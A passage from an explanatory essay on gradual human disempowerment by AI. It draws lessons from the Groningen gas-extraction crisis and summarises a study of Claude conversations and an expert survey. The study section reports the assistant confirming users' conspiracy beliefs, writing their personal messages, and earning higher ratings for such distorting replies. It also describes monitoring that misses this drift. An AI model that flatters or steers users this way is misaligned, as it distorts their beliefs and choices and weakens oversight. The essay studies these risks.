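Verdoes and Boin go further, concluding that NAM and the ministry actively suppressed the crisis because both wanted extraction to continue. NAM attacked van der Sluis personally. Neither NAM nor the KNMI saw a need for further research, although geologists in the United States and France had shown that gas extraction could cause earthquakes. The inquiry similarly concluded that the parties had deliberately limited what anyone learned about the field.

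Some of the early reassurance was probably an honest mistake rather than suppression. In 1990 the province, which had much less to gain from extraction, commissioned studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Delft University, and both found damaging earthquakes very unlikely. After the regulator's advice in 2013, such reassurance could no longer be excused as a mistake.

### Signals, attention and action

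The authorities in Groningen failed in three different ways, and a better alarm would have cured only one of them completely.

| Failure | When it was most evident | Would a better alarm have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No clear signal | Before 1989, with no seismometers near the gas fields | Yes |
| A signal without attention | 1993 to 2012, when experts accepted the cause but the national press showed little interest | Partly, if it had reached people outside NAM and the ministry |
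| Attention without action | 2013, when parliament debated the danger and output rose | No |

In a June 2023 parliamentary debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie aardgaswinning Groningen* (2023), one MP listed moments when a warning light should have come on. Ministers had seen these warnings, which included the regulator's advice in 2013, the Dutch Safety Board's findings in 2015 and residents' torchlit marches from 2016 to 2018.

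Some invented numbers show how little a better alarm may achieve alone. Suppose a slow harm has a 50 per cent chance of producing a clear signal, a clear signal has a 40 per cent chance of getting attention, and attention has a 10 per cent chance of leading to action. The chance of action is then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2 per cent

A perfect alarm would raise this to 4 per cent. With the old alarm and a 50 per cent chance that attention leads to action, it would be 10 per cent.

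NAM's permit could have included a circuit breaker, such as an automatic cut in output after any earthquake above magnitude 3. But the minister would have had to agree to this rule in advance and not waive it when the state needed the money.

### Who would act on a loss of influence?

The organisations best placed to act on signs of lost human influence often gain from delegating work to AI. If each of the housing office's 34 missing caseworkers would cost £45,000 a year, the council saves about £1.5 million a year by not replacing them. If an annual test showed that the remaining six could decide hardly any claims, fixing the problem would cost the council much of that sum. The AI supplier would lose fees if the council hired people again. A national government might face the same conflict on a larger scale if it came to rely on taxes from AI companies, especially because it would then have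 less need of its citizens' work and taxes.

None of them would have to hide anything. The council could commission another study or dispute how the test measures skill. It could also compensate individual tenants without changing the rule that harmed them, much as NAM paid for repairs while it kept extracting gas.

Lost influence is also harder to prove than earthquake damage. Groningen's residents could point to cracks in their walls, and many people watched an online video of soup tins falling from supermarket shelves at Huizinge. A tenant whose council can no longer change its rules has no comparable visible evidence.

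One remedy would be a rule like the Dutch law of 2016 that reversed the burden of proof, so that NAM had to show that its earthquakes had not caused a resident's damage. If the council had set a minimum share of claims that its caseworkers must be able to decide, a similar rule could require it to prove to an outside body each year that they still met that minimum, or stop adding functions to the system. The council would still have a conflict of interest, but uncertainty would count against it rather than its tenants.

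### What ended extraction, and what it depended on

The regulator could challenge NAM because it had the expertise to analyse the earthquakes itself. This expertise is a form of operating capacity. An AI regulator would lack that capacity if it could examine a supplier's system only with the supplier's own tools. But the Groningen regulator, though independent, could not enforce its advice, and Kamp did not follow that advice in 2013.

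Courts could overturn the government's decisions, not just advise on them. In 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled the government's extraction decisions. In 2017 another court called for an investigation into whether NAM employees were criminally liable. According to the inquiry, this changed how Shell and ExxonMobil behaved. Courts can rule against companies without having bargaining power over them, but they depend on the government to obey their rulings. If officials could no longer run a service without AI, the government might be unable to obey an order to stop using it, even if it wanted to.

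Residents organised in 2009 as the Groninger Bodem Beweging, and their campaign later brought the issue into the national press. They had little economic leverage, because gas would have kept flowing even if they had all gone on strike. Their success therefore counts against the claim that people become powerless once nobody needs their work. But they won as a small part of an electorate whose votes and taxes the state still needed. Even in the 1980s, gas supplied less than 20 per cent of state revenue. Gradual disempowerment would weaken the whole electorate, so a group like theirs would have fewer powerful allies. Residents also waited 31 years after the Assen earthquake for the decision to end extraction.

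Parliament voted for the inquiry in March 2019, too late for it to have caused that decision. The inquiry's strength was its access to 631,500 digital documents and to decision-makers, whom it questioned under oath. This is how the public learned about the substitute gas. Such an inquiry requires a parliament that can compel ministers and companies to answer, and members who can understand what they receive.

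NAM also faced financial pressure. Verdoes and Boin report that by the end of 2017 it owed about €1.2 billion in compensation, €1 billion for lost property value and €10 billion for strengthening buildings. The total is only about 3 per cent of what the field had earned over its lifetime, but NAM could cover it only from the remaining gas. Extraction was quickly becoming unprofitable, partly because residents and courts had made NAM pay for more of the harm. AI may become cheaper and more useful, so its users would probably face no similar pressure unless the law made them pay for the influence others lose.

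The substitute gas was the closest thing the Netherlands had to a fallback. More nitrogen capacity eventually made it possible to close the field without leaving homes cold. But in 2013, when the country could already have replaced a substantial part of Groningen's gas, the government let output rise.

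## Signs of disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants

Unlike Groningen's residents, who could feel the ground shake, someone who gradually hands her judgement to an AI assistant may notice nothing wrong, and may even like the assistant better for it. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the paper that introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment.

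### Beliefs, values and actions

The study defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not match their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, lead her to put economic needs first when she does not really believe in it, or draft a public comment that misstates her view and that she submits because she is short of time.

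Conversations rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could have one of these effects, which they called "disempowerment potential". They called an effect "actualised" only when the conversation contained evidence of it, such as the user expressing regret.

Under this definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A sailor who uses GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered. Deferring to someone does not count by itself.

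The definition would also exclude most of what went wrong in the housing office. The head of the office understood her situation and judged the rules by her own values, but she could not change them. She had lost operating capacity, while the study is about whether people still think and choose for themselves. Both losses matter, because even a person with plenty of skill and authority has little influence if she takes her aims from the assistant.

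### How the researchers classified conversations

The sample contained 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

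To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. In a separate test, the first model wrongly removed about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full method rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

These checks are too small to confirm the rates of rare events. The model rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe potential for false beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations it examined, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A test on 50 conversations could easily miss an error that rare. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

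### How often each pattern occurred

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy, or users let it make decisions in many parts of their lives. One group of users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, including emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

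About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Severe cases are rare, but the researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

There was evidence that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations with Claude, and that they had acted in ways that did not match their values in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a message never return to tell the assistant.

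Users mostly asked for this help. They wanted to know what to say or whether they were in the wrong, and they seldom argued with the answer. If the assistant had refused to reply, they would have thought it was broken.

### Good ratings and a rising trend

Users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. But users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false.

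Training an assistant to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common. Ordinary training may thus have little effect on the problem.

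The researchers also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. This was partly because users discussed relationships and other sensitive subjects more often, but the rates also rose within those subjects.

Even so, the trend may reflect changes in who leaves ratings more than changes in how people use Claude. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model halves the complaints, the disempowering share rises from 2 to 2.7 per cent even though nothing else has changed. The rise began around the time Anthropic released new models, but it continued for months, and the researchers could not identify its cause.

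### What an outage monitor would miss

Every conversation in the study took place while the service was working. The table shows what a typical monitoring system would record and what it would miss as users handed over more of their judgement.

| Signal | Would an outage monitor record it? | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Yes | Normal service |
| Error rate and response time | Yes | Normal service |
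| Number of conversations | Yes | Growth |
| User ratings | Often | Above-average satisfaction |
| False beliefs that the assistant confirms | No | More of them |
| Moral judgements and personal decisions that users hand over | No | More of them |
| Regret after acting on advice | No | Some, mostly outside the conversation |
| One person's reliance over several months | No | A slow increase |

The study would also miss the last signal, because it rates each conversation separately. Someone who asked every day whether to send a message could have 365 conversations in a year, all rated mild. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its safeguards, which mainly examine individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

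An outage would reveal some of this reliance. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependence, and some of the dependent users worried about message limits or losing access. A second assistant would spare them distress during an outage, but they would be just as dependent afterwards.

Outsiders can count complaints about an outage without a company's permission, but they need the company to give them access to study private conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run studies of Claude use through its privacy-preserving analysis tool. Independent monitoring of AI's influence would need this kind of access to continue and to extend to other companies.

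### From one conversation to a whole society

The study covers only one company's consumer service. It does not follow users over time, so it cannot show whether someone who let Claude write a difficult message later lost the ability to write her own or learned from the example. It also does not compare using Claude with what people would otherwise have done, such as asking a friend, who might have given worse advice with equal confidence.

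The researchers suggest how effects on individuals could spread to society. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their members have partly adopted the assistant's values, more of a society's work will reflect values that its people do not hold. But gradual disempowerment could happen even to people who think entirely for themselves, if employers and governments no longer needed them, so a low rate of distorted conversations would offer little reassurance.

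### Measuring influence across a society

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, but do not specify which levels would be dangerous. Some of these indicators are better suited to a threshold than others.

| Indicator | Could anyone set a threshold? | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Only roughly | Evidence on how governments treat citizens whose work and taxes they need less |
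| Share of major decisions that AI makes | Yes, within one organisation | A test of whether managers can explain and reverse the decisions |
| AI spending without supervision | Yes | The largest loss the organisation could absorb |
| Complexity of law | Yes, if it measures understanding | The principle that people should be able to understand the rules they live under |
| Close relationships between people and AI | Not yet | Long-term studies of how these relationships affect people |
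| Effect of votes on policy | Hardly | Comparison with earlier decades, though elections are few |

AI's share of GDP is hard even to define. Suppose a firm produces £10 million a year with workers and AI together, £2 million with workers alone and nothing with AI alone. Removing the AI would cut output by £8 million, and removing the workers would cut it by £10 million. Measured this way, their contributions add up to £18 million, more than the firm produces. Statisticians would have to choose a rule for dividing output between workers and AI, and the threshold would depend on that rule.

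The share of state revenue that does not depend on citizens' work may be a better guide to their leverage. Gas supplied about 18 per cent of Dutch revenue at its peak, and decades later voters still had enough power to help end the extraction. We cannot tell from one country how high the share can go before citizens lose their leverage, but comparing many countries that depend on oil or gas revenue might suggest a range.

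Counting an AI's decisions has a similar problem, because the total depends on how a decision is defined. If a manager approves 98 of an AI's 100 recommendations, the AI could be credited with 98 decisions or with none. An organisation could instead pick some of those decisions at random and ask the manager to defend them without the AI's help.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of laws as a proxy for whether people can understand them. Tax law was baffling long before AI, so a page limit would mean little. A government could test whether trained lawyers can work out, without AI, what a new law requires in ten ordinary cases. If they failed most of them, parliament would have good reason to send the law back.

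Votes are closest to what matters, but counting elections would not reveal disempowerment, and turnout could still look healthy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a possible future around 2049 in which elections continue and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend.

Researchers have begun to measure some of the indicators on this list. *Who's in Charge?* was not designed to test them, but its figures on attachment are relevant to close relationships with AI. It also cites a statistical analysis of British parliamentary speeches, which concluded that MPs were almost certainly using ChatGPT to write some of them (Tokamak, 2025), and a benchmark of how often assistants support human agency (Sturgeon et al., 2025). These studies measure how people use AI or how AI behaves, which is easier than measuring whether people could still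 change an outcome.

Combining everything into a single score would hide how influence is distributed and which decisions people can contest. Sienicki and Sienicki point out this limitation in the scale they use, which runs from 0 for no meaningful human influence to 1 for strong influence, and they treat it only as shorthand. A score of 0.6 could describe a society where everyone has some say or one where a few people have nearly all of it.

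### What 272 experts expected

Without good measurements, researchers have turned to expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

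One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which includes handing key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Among the participants, 127 claimed expertise in this risk. Experts did not rate it among the five most severe, but they gave it, like every other risk on the list, more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

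That figure also covers other catastrophes, including more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so it does not mean a 5 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues add that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The survey may also have understated slow risks. Its questions covered only a five-year period, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its severity scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, a closely related risk, ranked 20th for severity but 8th when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

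Several experts doubted that modest remedies would help much. One wrote that some uses of AI had already eroded people's agency and caused losses that pragmatic steps would not have prevented. Another expected people to neglect the problem for five years, although those years might offer the best chance to avoid the worst outcomes. This expert feared that society would come to depend on millions of AI agents and be unable to "just turn it off". A third observed that overreliance "evolves silently", unlike a technical failure.

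Experts were more worried about power centralisation, in which AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands. They put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at 18 per cent, or 11 per cent if pragmatic measures are taken. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards on AI models cannot solve this problem and that it calls for competition policy and labour protections.

### Would people really let it happen?

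Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that in accounts of gradual disempowerment, people are passive, and each loss of influence leads to further losses without resistance. He thinks this ignores how societies respond to new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in creative industries have gone on strike over AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

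Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions. He expects their paths to diverge, and possibly serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed. Fear of what AI might do could itself cause upheaval, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. He calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity".

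Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people may notice they are losing influence, but companies that profit from AI can spend money to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. AI could also help a state prevent protests before they begin. And if some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries where citizens have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies.

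Some of Jedlička's evidence supports the thesis he criticises. He concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also describes lock-in, in which an early choice becomes hard to reverse, as happened with the width of railway tracks. Lock-in could make dependence on AI permanent just as easily as it could preserve a human alternative.

An invented model shows how both sides could be partly right. Let I be human influence, from 0 to 1, and let a constant pressure a reduce it. People push back harder when they have lost more, but they also need some influence left to push with. Influence then changes at the rate

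dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − a

where b is the strength of resistance. If b is 1 and a is 0.2, influence falls from 1 to about 0.72 and stays there, because resistance balances the pressure. But if a shock pushes it below about 0.28, people are too weak to recover and it falls to zero. If a is above 0.25, resistance never catches up.

Jedlička is right that the thesis says too little about resistance, which might halt the decline long before people become powerless. But the successful resistance in Sweden and Groningen came from people their governments still needed, so it is weaker evidence about people who have already lost most of their leverage.

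### Is most delegation harmless?

Another objection is that people have always delegated, usually to their benefit, as when patients trust doctors or drivers follow GPS. Anthropic says the vast majority of conversations with Claude are helpful, and the study's figures are consistent with that. Much delegation is also easy to reverse, since a person who regrets sending a message Claude drafted can write the next one herself.

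Not every use of AI should be counted as a loss of human influence. According to Kulveit and colleagues, how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence is an unsolved research question. Until researchers can do this, a rising share of work done with AI is weak evidence for or against disempowerment.

But even if each delegation could be reversed on its own, it may not be possible to reverse them all together. Chin and colleagues describe how humanity's loss of control can build up from many local delegations, often rational ones. If the council's parking office wanted to stop using AI, it could borrow five caseworkers from housing, and housing could likewise borrow from parking. Once both offices have delegated their work and let their staff go, neither has anyone to lend. A council that asks each department whether it could manage without AI may therefore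 hear from all of them that it could, and should also ask how many could do so in the same month.
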